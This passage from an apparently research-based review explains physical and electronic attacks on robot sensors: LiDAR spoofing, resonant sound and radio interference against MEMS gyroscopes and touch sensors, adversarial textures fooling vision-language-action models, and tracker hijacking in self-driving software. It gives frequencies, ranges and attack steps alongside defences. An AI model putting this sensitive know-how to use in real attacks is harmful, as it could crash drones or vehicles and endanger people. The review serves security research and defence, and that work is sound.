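In simulation, the position errors were mostly well under a metre in low-scoring places and rose to several metres in high-scoring ones. But with one algorithm, KISS-ICP, injection caused an average error of 7.7 metres in a band of scores that the paper describes as low-risk. Placing the laser by this method produced errors 12.6 times as large as random placement did for removal, and 15.4 times as large for injection.

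The researchers then attacked a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c outdoors. The table gives the resulting error in its estimated path.

| Localisation algorithm | Removal | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The abstract's claim that errors exceeded 4.2 metres for all three algorithms is true only for removal attacks. Even the smallest error is large for a vehicle, since Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 metres as enough to touch the lane line on a local road. Injection did more damage in simulation, but the real equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the team limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres, which left fewer distant features to match, and the algorithms used no other sensor.

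### False walls that move

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to places with many features, such as city streets and rooms. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, but different parts of the curve push the position estimate in different directions, so much of the effect cancels out. D-SLAMSpoof injects a flat wall or a corner, whose false points push the estimate more consistently.

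The false wall also moves towards or away from the robot. Scan matching treats the surroundings as mostly still, so if a wall seems to come half a metre closer between two scans, the software can mistake this for the robot moving half a metre forward. The wall can't move too quickly, because the software ignores pairs of points that are further apart than a set limit. In the simulations, which supported this account, the error was largest when the wall moved by almost exactly the limit from one scan to the next, and halving the limit halved the most damaging speed.

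In simulations on three courses, with 100 laser positions on each, a stationary false wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 22.8% of trials, compared with 87.2% for D-SLAMSpoof. In a real indoor test with a VLP-16, D-SLAMSpoof succeeded nearly 100% of the time against three algorithms. That rate comes from running the software 100 times on each recorded dataset with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks, so it shows only that the result is repeatable in software.

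Two of the three algorithms, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with an IMU. *SLAMSpoof* had suggested this kind of sensor fusion as a possible defence, but the later results show that it isn't enough when the software still accepts the false points. But D-SLAMSpoof needs a LiDAR with a known scan pattern, so timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting should make the attack much harder.

The same paper proposes a defence, ISD-SLAM, that keeps the two sources of information apart. It compares the movement that SLAM reports with dead reckoning, an estimate from the IMU or wheel sensors alone, and calculates

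*D* = *w*₁ · (difference in direction) + *w*₂ · (difference in speed),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ come from earlier simulations. If a robot's wheels show it rolling forward at 1 metre per second while SLAM reports 6, *D* rises sharply. Once *D* passes a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the SLAM position and relies on dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

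On two test courses, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors the attacks caused. It also prevented the sudden jumps in position that FAST-LIO2 showed without it. Nagata and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation, and they say that choosing the weights remains difficult when the route is unknown. Dead reckoning also drifts. If the wheel sensors overstate distance by 1%, the estimate is a metre off after 100 metres, so the defence gives a robot time to stop safely but cannot replace LiDAR indefinitely.

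### Mirrors, radio waves and other sensors

An attacker can falsify a LiDAR's distances without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary mirrors. If a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror and another 5 to an object, then returns the same way, the LiDAR records a point behind the mirror, 15 metres away in the direction the pulse was sent. A mirror can also deflect the pulse so that it never returns, which hides whatever is behind the mirror. The paper reports that mirrors caused false detections and emergency braking in a test vehicle running Autoware. Pulse fingerprinting doesn't help, because the returning pulse is the LiDAR's own and carries the right code. However, the attack depends on geometry, so a false point may vanish or move when the vehicle moves.

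Radio waves can enter a LiDAR's electronics as they do a camera's. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), Jin, Jiang and colleagues identify three vulnerable parts: the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the device, and the mechanism that steers the beam. Interference in the receiving circuit can produce a voltage like the one a reflection would cause, so the LiDAR records a false point. Interference with the steering could make the LiDAR assign a correct distance to the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues cite 16,000 injected points for this attack, more than twice the figure for the 2024 laser attack. Coating or filtering the LiDAR's window would not stop the attack, because the false signal doesn't come through the optics.

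Malicious code inside a LiDAR could add or delete points before the data leaves the sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) demonstrated this in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* with code they had installed themselves.

Some robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one, and its distance is

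*Z* = *f* · *B* / *s*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing of the lenses and *s* the shift. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a shift of 21 pixels means 4 metres and one of 42 means 2 metres. *DoubleStar* (2022) exploited the matching step. It used two light sources, so that the software could pair the glare from one source in the left picture with the glare from the other in the right. The software then calculated a distance from a shift that no real object had caused. A drone that avoids obstacles this way may stop or swerve in front of empty air. Stronger light alone would not have this effect, since the same bright spot in both pictures gives the true distance of the lamp.

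Automotive radar measures distance with radio waves, usually by sending a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen, and the radar calculates the delay from the difference between the two frequencies. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, a difference of 3 megahertz means a delay of 100 nanoseconds, which puts the object 15 metres away. An attacker can create a false object by transmitting a copy of the signal with the right timing. Making the object convincing is harder because radar also measures speed, from small changes between successive echoes. If a false car gets 10 metres closer every second while its measured speed is zero, software can check for the mismatch. Strong radio noise is a simpler way to hide real objects, and it affects pedestrians more than cars because pedestrians return weaker echoes. Randomly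 varying the signal's timing or slope makes false objects harder to place, much as timing randomisation does in a LiDAR, but it doesn't stop noise from drowning out a weak echo.

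## How can sound and radio waves corrupt a robot's sense of motion and touch?

When ISD-SLAM discards a corrupted LiDAR position, it falls back on wheel sensors or an IMU. That helps only if those sensors are accurate, and sound can corrupt an IMU's readings. The accelerometers and gyroscopes in most drones, phones and small robots are microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), tiny moving structures built into chips. Sound can shake the spring-mounted mass inside each one.

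### A mass on springs

When an accelerometer speeds up, its mass lags behind and stretches the springs. If *k* is the stiffness of the springs, *m* the mass and *d* its displacement, the acceleration is

*a* = *k* · *d* / *m*.

Electrodes measure *d*, and circuits amplify, filter and digitise the result.

A mass on springs also has a natural, or resonant, frequency at which it vibrates most easily:

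*f*₀ = (1/2π) · √(*k*/*m*).

Combining the two equations gives *d* = *a* / (2π*f*₀)². For a resonant frequency of 5,000 hertz, an acceleration equal to gravity (1 g) moves the mass by only about 10 nanometres. Sound is a pressure wave, so it also pushes on the mass. At the resonant frequency, each push arrives in step with the mass's movement and adds to it, until friction removes as much energy as the sound supplies. Sound far too weak to move a robot can therefore move the mass as far as a hard jolt would, and the electrodes measure the displacement the same way in both cases.

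Stiffer springs would raise the sensor's resonant frequency but make the sensor less sensitive, because doubling the frequency would cut the displacement to a quarter. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) describes this as one of the drawbacks of a more secure design.

A MEMS gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating along a line. When the sensor turns, the Coriolis effect accelerates the mass sideways by 2*ωv*, where *ω* is the rate of turn and *v* is the mass's speed. The gyroscope calculates the rate of turn from this sideways movement. Sound near the gyroscope's resonant frequency can produce the same movement when the sensor isn't turning. Accelerometers typically resonate at a few thousand hertz, which people can hear. Most gyroscopes resonate near or above 20,000 hertz, too high for most adults to hear.

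A robot reads these sensors only tens to thousands of times a second, so aliasing makes such fast vibrations look like a slow sway or steady motion.

### Sound that made a drone fall

Engineers had known for years that loud noise made MEMS gyroscopes less accurate. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, asked whether an attacker could use this to bring down a drone. They exposed 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers to tones and found that seven resonated. At the worst frequency, the readings of a motionless gyroscope varied up to 31 times as much as in silence.

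The other eight models may not be safe. The manufacturers' data sheets listed resonant frequencies for five of them, but the team failed to find these frequencies, perhaps because the steps between its test tones were too wide.

The researchers then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and attached a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope. The first drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software calculated motor commands from the measured rotation and how quickly that measurement changed. The sound made both values very large, so the commands jumped between their minimum and maximum. The software never checked whether the readings were plausible.

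The second drone kept flying normally. Sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, which affects heading but not balance, and the drone also measured its heading with a magnetic compass.

Son and colleagues calculated a maximum range of about 17 centimetres with the same speaker. They also calculated a range of 37 metres for a much more powerful loudspeaker, based on how sound weakens with distance, but they didn't test the attack on a drone from that far away.

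Simple barriers made of paper, acrylic, aluminium or foam worked about equally well, reducing the disturbance to between 16% and 60% of its original size, depending on the axis. In a simulation of the first drone, 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to swing all the motor commands across their full range, so a barrier that leaves 60% on one axis might not be enough.

### Choosing an accelerometer's reading

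Trippel and colleagues showed that an attacker could use sound to control an accelerometer's readings, as well as to disrupt them. They tested two units of each of 20 models from five manufacturers and found two separate weaknesses in the circuits that process the signal from the sensor's moving mass.

In 15 models (75%), the filter in front of the digitiser let some of the vibration through. Aliasing then turned it into a false reading, which the researchers could shape by varying the sound. In digital accelerometers, this control lasted only a second or two because the sensors didn't sample at perfectly regular intervals. With analogue accelerometers connected to a digitiser that sampled more regularly, it lasted tens of seconds.

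In 13 models (65%), the vibration overloaded the amplifier. Suppose the vibration would swing the signal between +10 and −10, but the amplifier's output is limited to between +2 and −4. This uneven clipping shifts the signal's average from zero to about −0.8. The filter removes the fast vibration but keeps the average, so the accelerometer's output shows a steady acceleration. This attack doesn't depend on when the sensor takes its samples, and the researchers could maintain it indefinitely.

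The two groups overlap. Seventeen models had at least one weakness, and the three without a measurable response were all automotive sensors from Murata. Two other Murata models responded only weakly, with false readings of at most 0.15 g, compared with 7.9 g for the most affected model. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger, which suggests that miniaturisation contributes to the vulnerability.

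To test complete devices, the researchers played a sound file on a smartphone that controlled a toy car by tilt. The phone's own speaker disturbed its accelerometer, and the car drove forwards, stopped and reversed even though nobody tilted the phone. They also made a motionless Fitbit fitness tracker count 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. Neither device compared the accelerometer's readings with another source before acting on them.

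### Turning a gyroscope that isn't moving

The *WALNUT* sensor tests used exposed accelerometers whose output the researchers could watch. An attacker usually faces a sealed device and can't see its readings. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, studied this harder case and found that small irregularities in sampling matter a great deal. If a vibration completes *n* cycles between samples and the sampling rate changes by Δ*F*, the frequency of the false signal changes by

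−*n* · Δ*F*.

A gyroscope that takes 200 samples a second records one sample for every 100 cycles of a 20,000-hertz tone, so the false signal looks like a steady turn. If the sampling rate changes by 0.01 samples a second, the false signal shifts by 1 hertz and looks like a sway that goes back and forth once a second.

A false turning rate that sways back and forth does little lasting harm to a robot's estimate of its heading, because the errors cancel. If the false rate swings between +1 and −1 radian per second (about 57 degrees per second) over a two-second cycle, the estimated heading drifts by about 36 degrees in the first second and returns in the next.

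Tu and colleagues found two ways to prevent this cancellation. The first was to make the sound louder while the false turn went in the desired direction and quieter when it reversed. If the peak false turning rate is *A*, this gives an average of at most *A*/π, or about 0.32*A*. The second was to change the tone slightly so that the false reading rose again instead of reversing, which gives an average of 2*A*/π, or about 0.64*A*.

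The first method made a motionless iPhone 5 register a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds. The second made an iPhone 7 register 372 degrees in the same time. The second method was more efficient, averaging 58% of the peak rate compared with 15% for the first, but the iPhone 7's total was lower because the sound affected its gyroscope much less.

Both methods require knowing the direction of the false reading at each moment. The researchers inferred this from the device's behaviour, such as which way a scooter's wheels turned, and adjusted the sound by hand. In a separate test, a phone app read the gyroscope directly and automatically adjusted the sound it played through the phone's speaker. It turned the direction shown in Google Maps by about 390 degrees in 32 seconds, then back by about as much.

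The team tested 25 products. "Controllable" in the table means the researchers could influence the direction of the false motion and the device's response to it.

| Type of device | Tested | Controllable | Slightly controllable | Only disrupted | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-balancing scooters and unicycle | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-balancing robots | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera stabilisers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
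| Aids for people with hand tremors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smartphones | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virtual- and augmented-reality devices | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion-controlled computer mice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gyroscopic screwdrivers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soldering iron | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One of the phones was an iPhone 5S. Son and colleagues had expected its compact casing to protect it, but Tu and colleagues affected its gyroscope from up to 5.6 metres away. A casing that blocks one attack may not block a stronger or better-tuned one.

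Sound had some effect on one small robot from 7.8 metres away, but for half of the 23 affected devices the maximum distance was 1.6 metres or less. The researchers estimate that an attacker could control a device only from a third to a half of its maximum distance. They tested the scooters with no rider and the wheels off the ground, and they acknowledge that a rider's movements could counteract the attack. Following a moving target while adjusting the sound remained an unsolved practical problem.

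The effect after the sound stopped depended on the device's other sensors. The camera stabilisers used gravity to gradually correct a false tilt, which limited how far the researchers could turn them. Gravity can't be used to correct a false heading, because rotating a device around a vertical axis doesn't change the direction in which it senses gravity. One of the screwdrivers had no correction, so the false angle stayed in its memory and its motor kept running after the sound ended.

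In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared the protections that these early studies proposed and showed that most needed hardware changes. The team instead tried to recover the true readings from the corrupted ones.

### A false motion reading that blurs a picture

A false motion reading can also blur a camera's picture. Many cameras use a motion sensor to detect shaking and move the lens or image sensor to compensate. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to make the motion sensor register movement while the camera was still. The stabiliser compensated for this false movement, which blurred the picture.

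A rough formula gives the length of the blur. If the false turning rate is *ω*, the exposure time *E* and the focal length *f* in pixels, the image slides across the sensor by about

*b* = *f* · *ω* · *E*.

A false rotation rate of 0.5 radians per second produces a blur 10 pixels long if the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the exposure is 20 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the blur is half a pixel long. This kind of blur should therefore be worse in dim light, when cameras use longer exposures, provided the stabiliser has enough room to move.

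Blur can hide an object by smearing its edges, or make the detector report an object that isn't there because the smeared shapes resemble one. It can also make the detector assign an object to the wrong class. The journal version, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2024), reports all three effects in tests of five object detectors. One was the detector in Baidu's Apollo platform, and the other four, all from 2020 or earlier, were YOLO versions 3 to 5 and Faster R-CNN. The paper also covers two lane detectors.

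TPatch, a 2023 attack, uses the blur to trigger a printed patch, much as *L-HAWK* later did with a laser stripe. The patch is designed to have little effect in a sharp picture but to mislead the detector when the stabiliser blurs it in a particular way. Sound doesn't have to hit the lens, which makes aiming easier, but the attack works only on cameras whose stabilisers rely on a vulnerable motion sensor.

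### Radio waves between the sensor and the flight controller

All the acoustic attacks depend on finding a sensor that resonates. Jang, Cho and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (2023) by attacking the connection between a drone's IMU and its flight controller. The mass inside the sensor moves normally and the sensor measures it correctly, but radio interference corrupts the measurements on their way to the controller.

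One wrong bit can cause a large error. Suppose a gyroscope measures turning rates from −250 to +250 degrees per second and sends each reading as a 16-bit number in the usual signed format, where the first bit marks negative values. Flipping that bit turns a reading of zero into −250 degrees per second. A flight controller that accepts the reading will try to correct a rapid spin that isn't happening.

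Jang and colleagues found that the most disruptive frequency depended on the control board rather than the sensor model, so replacing a vulnerable gyroscope with one that doesn't resonate wouldn't stop their radio attack. They also argue that acoustic attacks are easy to defeat with plastic shielding, which doesn't block radio waves, or with additional sensors. But the barriers Son and colleagues tested varied in effectiveness, which suggests that acoustic shielding isn't always so easy.

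The interference immediately disabled real drones in the team's experiments. Because it used a frequency to which the board was especially sensitive, it needed much less power than an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disrupt electronics over a wide area. Unlike the sound attacks by Tu and colleagues, it brought drones down rather than steering them.

The researchers had difficulty testing the attack on commercial drones from a distance. A separate note, *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, reports that they used more than 100 watts, which radio regulations allowed only inside a shielded chamber. The chamber blocked GPS, without which a drone with a Pixhawk flight controller couldn't hover and one from the manufacturer DJI needed at least 15 metres of height. These conditions made it hard to establish how the attack would perform against an ordinary drone in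 open air.

### False forces at a robot's fingertips

Robot hands use touch sensors to measure how firmly they grip an object. One type contains Hall-effect sensors, which turn a magnetic field into a voltage. Pressing the soft fingertip changes the field, and software calculates the size and direction of the force from the change in voltage. If radio interference adds to the voltage, the software calculates a force that isn't there.

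In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) tested radio interference on a commercial robot fingertip. They pressed known weights onto it and trained a classifier to recognise each weight from the readings, then repeated the measurements with a radio probe nearby.

| Measurement | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Measured force divided by true force | 1.00 | 9.20 |
| Agreement in direction (1 is perfect) | 0.99 | 0.56 |
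| Classifier precision | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Classifier recall | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. Zero for both means the classifier got nothing right. Kong and colleagues explain that the interference pushed the readings far outside the range they had trained it on. A reading nine times as large as expected should be easy to flag with a simple check.

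The standard deviation was 8.90, almost as large as the average of 9.20, so the experiment shows severe disruption rather than control over the false force. The error in direction is also uncertain, because the abstract gives 65 degrees, but an agreement score of 0.56, which is the cosine of the angle, corresponds to about 56 degrees. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

If a robot adjusts its grip to keep the measured force constant, a reading that is too high makes its hand loosen. With a target of 35 newtons and a reading consistently 9.2 times the true force, the hand settles at a true force of about 3.8 newtons and may drop the object. A reading that is too low makes the hand tighten, which could crush the object.

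Kong and colleagues illustrate the second case with a simulated robot arm gripping an object with about 35 newtons of force. The false reading falls to almost zero, as if the object had slipped. But in the physical experiment, the readings increased on average, and the paper reports no test in which interference reduced a real fingertip's reading to zero. In the simulation, the true grip force also stays constant after the attack, so the crushing is a prediction about what a controller would do next.

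The three-page study tested one type of sensor, with the probe less than a centimetre away. A transmitter would have to be attached to the hand or hidden in the object to get that close during normal work, and the researchers tried neither. They left the attack's range and power requirements to future work, along with tests of fingertips that measure touch through electrical resistance, capacitance or light.

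## How do attacks exploit movement, memory and timing?

A robot rarely acts on a single measurement. As it moves, it sees the same object from several sides, remembers where things were and combines data that different sensors recorded at nearly the same moment. This helps it correct brief errors, but attackers also exploit it. Some attacks alter objects in the scene and leave the sensors working correctly. DejaVu, an attack from 2025, changes only the recording times that the robot assigns to its sensor data.

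### From pixels to objects

Nobody can change a real room pixel by pixel. A person can repaint a chair, turn it or move a lamp, and each of these changes many pixels at once. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, asked whether changes of this kind could also fool a neural network. They put a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene, in front of an image classifier:

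prediction = *f*(*r*(*N*, *L*, *m*)).

Here *r* is the renderer, *f* the classifier, *N* the surface normals (the direction each small piece of surface faces), *L* the lighting and *m* the material. The researchers calculated how a slight change in each parameter would affect the prediction, then adjusted the parameters step by step until the classifier gave a wrong answer.

Attacks on physical parameters succeeded less often than attacks on pixels. Against the classifier ResNet-34, changing pixels worked on 99.6% of 233 pictures, while changing only the lighting worked on 14.2% and changing only the material worked on 3.4%. Changing all three physical parameters together worked on 94.9% but altered the picture about three times as much as the pixel attack.

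Surface normals seem to be an exception, at 88.4%, but the description of the surface was as detailed as the picture itself. The attack could therefore adjust it almost pixel by pixel, and the resulting pattern would be hard to carve into a real object. With a more realistic renderer, Zeng and colleagues allowed changes only in colour, position, rotation and lighting. Within the same number of steps, this attack worked on 6 of 102 pictures, and the pixel attack worked on all 102.

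These experiments gave the classifier one fixed view of each object, but a moving robot sees an object from many angles. If a robot drives 2 metres in a straight line past a sofa, and is 1 metre from it halfway along, its viewing angle changes by 90 degrees. A pattern that works from only one angle would affect a few frames of that drive. Researchers attacking a moving robot therefore use a technique called expectation over transformation, in which they design a change that works on average over many viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions.

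### Choosing which views to attack

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to agents that explore a simulated house to answer a question. An agent starts at a random place, finds its way to the relevant object and answers from what it has seen. When asked which room the chessboard is in, the agent may learn more from the nearby sofa and laptop than from the chessboard itself.

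The attack first works out which of the agent's past views had the most influence on its answer. It does this by calculating how strongly small changes in each view's internal features would raise or lower the probability of the correct answer. It keeps the three most influential views and selects the objects visible in them. It then alters the textures of those objects. The combined change for object *m* is

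Δ*φ*ₘ = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *g*ₘₖ,

where the sum covers the selected views in which the object appears, *w*ₖ is the influence of view *k*, and *g*ₘₖ is the texture change that the view calls for. Suppose a sofa appears in two views with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If the first view calls for making a patch of fabric 10 levels brighter and the second for making it 5 levels darker, the combined change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 5 levels brighter.

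The full objective is to find altered objects *x*′ that minimise

*E*_c [ *P*(*y* | *R*(*x*′, *c*)) + λ · ‖*R*(*x*′, *c*) − *R*(*x*, *c*)‖ ].

*R*(*x*, *c*) is the picture of the original objects *x* under viewing conditions *c*, and *E*_c is the average over those conditions. The first term is the probability that the agent gives the correct answer *y*. The second measures how much the picture has changed, and λ sets the weight of that term. The researchers averaged over five viewpoints around each object and allowed no pixel to change by more than 32 levels out of 255, four times the common limit of 8.

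The table shows the accuracy of PACMAN, the agent the attack was designed against, on tasks that began 10, 30 or 50 steps from the target. MeshAdv is an earlier attack on static three-dimensional scenes.

| Scene | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
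| Spatiotemporal attack | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

The altered scenes still misled the agent when the researchers changed its starting point or asked another question about the same object, and its accuracy stayed at or below about 10%. But the attack was weaker when they drew the altered scenes with the simulator's original renderer instead of the one they used to design the textures. They suggest that image compression and small differences between the renderers removed part of the pattern. All the tests took place in simulation, and a real camera would add larger differences.

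The team also tried adversarial training, in which the agent trains on attacked scenes. They tested the retrained agent on 110 questions in five houses, using new attacks designed against it. Its accuracy under attack was 23.56%, compared with 5.67% for the original agent and 8.49% for one trained on random noise, but this was still only about half of PACMAN's accuracy in unaltered scenes.

### Is memory the cause?

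Liu, Huang and colleagues designed their attack around agents' use of past observations to make decisions. If memory were the main weakness, an agent without memory should resist the attack better. Their results include one such agent, NAV-React, which navigates without using past views. In a separate navigation test, they altered the scene to make agents stop too early and measured how far from the target the agents ended up.

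| Agent | Navigation memory | Accuracy, 50 steps, unaltered and attacked | Increase in final distance, 30 steps | Increase in final distance, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | Yes | 39.9%, 3.4% | 31% | 46% |
| NAV-GRU | Yes | 38.3%, 5.2% | 20% | 38% |
| NAV-React | No | 37.6%, 5.4% | 4% | 37% |

NAV-React answered almost as badly as the others, but this is a weak test because its answering stage may still combine several views. The navigation results are more informative, and the fairest comparison is with NAV-GRU because the researchers didn't design the textures for either agent. On 50-step tasks, the attack affected the two about equally, so navigation memory can't be necessary for it to work. On 30-step tasks, NAV-React did better, so memory may still play a smaller part.

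The number of altered objects seems to matter more than the number of past views used. For question answering, using more past views added little, while altering more objects made the attack much stronger, up to about five objects. On questions about where things are, accuracy was 4.67% when the attack altered several objects and 28.51% when it altered one. (The paper reports these figures as success rates, but they make sense only as remaining accuracy.) Much of the advantage over static methods may therefore come from changing the surroundings as a whole.

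### Later attacks on moving robots

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to VLA models in *Tex3D*. They put an adversarial texture on the object that a robot arm has to handle and adjusted the texture to push the model's actions as far as possible from its normal ones. They gave more weight to moments when the picture was changing quickly or abruptly. In one example, the weight was 0.90 as the arm grasped the object, 0.37 as it reached, and 0.20 at the beginning and end.

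The table shows how often the robot failed, averaged over four groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated test for robot arms. The attacker had access to each model's internals.

| Model | No attack | Random noise on texture | Texture designed for one frame | *Tex3D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 69.0% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 63.5% | 76.0% |
| π₀ | 4.6% | 10.7% | 52.6% | 71.8% |
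| π₀.₅ | 2.8% | 7.4% | 45.4% | 69.3% |

A texture designed for a single frame already caused roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the increase in failures. Planning for the whole movement made the attack stronger, but how it weighted the frames made a modest difference. Against OpenVLA, weighting every frame equally produced a failure rate of 82.1%, 6 points below the full method. *Tex3D* describes these models as basing each decision on the current picture and the instruction, with no record of earlier pictures. This is further evidence that an attack on a moving robot can work even if the robot has no memory.

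Movement weakened flat adversarial patches more than it weakened the *Tex3D* textures. In simulation, the patches caused failure in every attempt under the original conditions, but in only 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. The textures still caused failure in more than 80% of attempts. Chen and colleagues also tested 3D-printed textured objects on a real robot arm. The arm failed in about 67% of attempts with these objects, and in 41% to 51% with flat patches, depending on how far the objects were from their planned positions.

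An attacker without access to the target model's internals would succeed less often. Textures designed for one model, OpenVLA, made another, π₀.₅, fail in 28% to 37% of attempts.

Other recent attacks require less knowledge of the robot's future movement. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) studies an attacker who designs a patch from only the first few frames of a task, because someone who leaves a patch on a table can't see the rest of the task in advance. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a textured sphere 3 centimetres wide that interferes with many tasks, in simulation and in the real world.

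*FlyTrap* (2025) exploits a camera drone's own movement, using a patterned umbrella to draw it closer to the person it is following. Suppose a drone keeps its distance by holding the person at a constant height in the picture. If the pattern makes the tracking software draw its box around the person at half the true height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the expected height. The researchers tested commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir, as well as drones whose software they knew, and pulled them close enough for someone to capture them, attack their sensors or make them crash.

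### Errors that remain in the scene

A robot can keep failing after an attack ends because its earlier actions have changed the scene. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by adding an adversarial patch to a simulated robot's camera images, then removing it. The robot, which ran OpenVLA-OFT, continued from wherever its arm and the objects had ended up.

A robot might fail to recover simply because it made large errors, whatever their cause. To test this, the researchers added errors of the same size to the robot's actions, either in one random direction throughout or in a new random direction each time. They also tried a patch of the same size with a random pattern. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task after the interference stopped. Without interference, it succeeded every time.

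| Duration | Adversarial patch | Equal errors, one direction | Equal errors, changing direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 2 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After two seconds, the robot recovered from random errors in nearly nine out of ten cases, but from the adversarial patch in only about one in three. The size of the errors can't explain this gap. An adversarial patch seems to push the arm in directions that matter for the task, while many random errors are harmless.

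Wu and colleagues also trained the model further on situations that attacks had produced. With the patch still in view, the retrained version raised the success rate from 7.7% to 47.4% when it took control 0.4 seconds after the attack began to affect the robot's actions, but it helped much less when it took control later. A detector that needs several seconds to raise an alarm could therefore identify an attack correctly but too late for the retrained model to help much. These results come from a digital patch at a fixed position in simulated images, so recovery times for a real robot could be quite different.

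### Errors that remain in the tracker

Self-driving software often keeps a record of each nearby object's position and speed, called a track. A Kalman filter, which combines predictions with new measurements, predicts where the object will be in the next frame. The software matches each newly detected box to the closest prediction and updates that object's track.

Two rules protect the tracks from brief errors. A new track begins only after the software has detected an object in *H* frames, and an existing one ends only after *R* frames without a match. At 30 frames per second, commonly recommended values are 6 frames (0.2 seconds) for *H* and 60 frames (2 seconds) for *R*.

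These rules make it hard to erase an object by hiding it from the detector. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker would have to hide the object for 60 frames in a row, and equates this with a success rate above 98% per frame. But if the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, a 98% rate gives only a 30% chance of hiding the object in all 60. A 90% chance would require a rate of about 99.8% per frame.

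Their attack, tracker hijacking, uses the track's own prediction. It replaces the object's box with a false one slightly to the side. If *M* is the mismatch between the false box and the track, the attack chooses the shift δ that gives the largest *M* while keeping

*M*(box + δ, track) ≤ λ,

where λ is the largest mismatch that the software accepts. The software then treats the shift as real movement. Suppose the box moves 10 pixels to the left and the filter responds by setting the track's speed to 5 pixels per frame. One second after the attack stops, the track is 150 pixels away from where it should be. The real object no longer matches it and has to wait *H* frames for a new track.

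The researchers tested this on 20 driving videos with the detector YOLOv3. On average, hijacking took only two or three attacked frames. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, whereas hiding the object from the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. One frame was enough for hijacking in 30% to 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new measurements. Success means that the real object no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped, not that a car would have crashed.

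The two scenarios have different consequences. Attacking a parked car can create a track that seems to move into the lane and lasts up to two seconds, during which a vehicle at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres. That could easily cause an emergency stop. Attacking a car ahead can make its track drift out of the lane, but the real car gets a new track after 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres. Such a short gap seems less likely to cause a crash unless the cars are already close together or the attack continues.

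Shortening *R* to 5 frames would limit a false track to a sixth of a second, but an attacker could then erase a real object by hiding it for 5 frames. Hijacking still needed only two or three frames under such settings.

Jia and colleagues changed the videos digitally and didn't test a physical patch. *ControlLoc* (2024) later carried out a hijacking attack in the physical world. According to the survey *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the driving systems Apollo and Autoware make it harder for a detection to match a track of a different object type. An attacker who makes a car look like a truck may therefore break the car's track without hiding the car or moving its box. The survey also reports that tracking and motion prediction can magnify small detection errors, which may let an attacker compensate for a signal that works poorly at close range.

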